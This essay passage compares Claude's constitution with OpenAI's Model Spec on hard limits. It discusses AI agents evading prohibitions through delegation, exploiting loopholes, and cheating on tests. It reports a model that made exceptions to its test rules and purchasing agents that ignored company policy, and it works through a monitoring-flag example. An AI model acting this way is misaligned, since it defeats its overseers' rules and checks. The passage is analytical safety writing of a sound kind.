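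The hard constraints are side constraints in Nozick's sense. They limit Claude's own actions and do not require it to stop others from doing the same things. Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by declining to act. Under the constitution, they are meant mainly for flagrant cases, in which Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing the prohibited thing. Claude uses its broader judgment in less certain cases.

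This is a sensible answer to the gray-zone problem, at least on paper, because an action that stops just short of a hard constraint would usually still be very bad by the constitution's other standards. The approach depends on Claude's values being good enough to keep it from taking such actions. If they are not, the hard constraints will stop only the most obvious harms.

The "red lines" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are principles the company commits to in its approach to model behavior, unlike red lines that warn a rival. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, organizes the guidance around five values and says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these values, minimizing harm,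 means both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of actions. A model that considered only the boundaries would therefore not be fully following the guidance.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the red lines unchanged. He sees the Spec as a set of deontological principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. Two additions to the Spec bear directly on gray-zone methods: a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and a note that models should not get around prohibitions by delegation or indirect action. Such workarounds closely resemble a state's use of proxies.

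Both documents call for a model to use judgment within fixed limits, so they are more alike than this contrast suggests. They differ more in how they try to secure good conduct near those limits. Anthropic relies mainly on Claude's character and its understanding of the reasons for the limits, while OpenAI relies more on the model's grasp of what people want and on an order of priority among instructions. It is too early to know which approach works better. OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's test, but those rates reflect all of a model's training, and the first results came only weeks after the new Spec appeared.

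Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. If a request is illegal, cruel and dangerous, the example does not show which of those features should determine the answer. This criticism is relevant to the analogy because gray-zone conduct consists of hard cases.

Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Claude's constitution guarantees the behavior it describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Publishing the rules still helps outsiders judge whether a model has broken them, which is otherwise up to the company that wrote the rules and sells the model. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest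 article* credits the constitution with contributing meaningfully to transparency and accountability, partly because it defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples.

### Which lessons transfer

Counting acts together, as the accumulation-of-events doctrine does, should work better for AI agents than for states. The doctrine often fails with states because a victim cannot prove who was behind each incident, but a developer can usually record which model took which action. The developer also does not need to show that the acts had a common purpose, because it can fix the model either way. A thousand copies of a model may each do a little harm without any of them planning the total harm.

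Suppose a monitoring system wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions and correctly flags half of the harmful ones. In 1,000 actions, a well-behaved agent will trigger about 10 flags, while an agent that slips in 30 slightly harmful actions will trigger about 25. No single flag proves misconduct, but if the errors are independent, a well-behaved agent would very rarely reach 25 by chance. The developer can then investigate without treating the total as proof. This is much easier than deciding how many fires in Europe equal an armed attack, where a mistake could start a war.

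Leaving a line vague is a worse idea. Vague red lines deter only a challenger that fears the response. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* suggests that an agent without that fear may choose whichever reading suits its other instructions. The model would also learn where the line is fairly quickly during training, because it makes so many attempts and each reward gives it some information.

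Leaving an AI agent unsure how it will be checked is more useful than leaving it unsure what the rule is. Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. A developer can likewise state plainly what it forbids without announcing how it will check. Kennedy's 1962 warning over Cuba also left only the response vague, but that vagueness was meant to frighten. Private tests instead make it harder for training to produce a model that behaves well only on the test.

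Judging by purpose transfers best to AI agents, though it has its own danger. Governments struggle to use it because they rarely see a rival's orders. The developer of an AI agent can often read a record of its actions and some of its reasoning, as AISI did when it used another language model to look for cheating. An agent that follows the purpose of a rule has no reason to look for actions that the wording misses, and so has little reason to use substitution or delegation.

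An agent may use a rule's purpose as an excuse to break the rule. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules of its test and made exceptions anyway, and the purchasing agents had reasons for ignoring company policy. OpenAI's new Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz thought that it helps to tell a model to do what people mean, and that language models are good at doing so, but doubted that this would ultimately be enough.

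A reasonable compromise is to use the purpose of a serious prohibition to broaden it but never to narrow it. An agent would have to avoid any action that plainly defeats the rule's aim, even if the wording permits it. If the agent thought the aim did not apply to a forbidden action, it could stop and ask but not go ahead. Such an agent will sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a legitimate question about how a disease spreads. That is acceptable for a few grave prohibitions, where a mistaken refusal usually does far less harm than a mistaken exception. For ordinary workplace rules, the refusals would soon do more harm than good, and it would be better for people to correct a rule when it gives a foolish result.
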